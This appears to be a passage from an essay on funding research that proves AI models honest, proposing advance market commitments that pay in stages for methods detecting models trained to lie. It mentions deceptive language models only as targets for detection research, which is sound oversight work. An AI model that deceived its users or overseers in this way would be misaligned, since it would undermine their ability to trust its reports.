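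Lack of demand probably isn't holding this research back. A company would have good reasons to pay for proof that its model is honest, because the proof would help it reassure customers, regulators and its own staff. A large promised payment might attract more researchers or persuade investors to back them. But most researchers are stuck because they don't know how to solve the problem or how to recognise a solution, and they need salaries, compute and access to models while they work on it.

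A funder that still wanted to pay for results could follow Frontier and buy partial ones. It might pay first for a method that catches models trained to lie about one subject, and later for one that catches several kinds of deception its inventors had never seen. Experts would have to judge whether each step was progress. If researchers eventually agreed on a trustworthy test, the funder could offer an AMC for audits that used the method, because those audits would by then be a close product.
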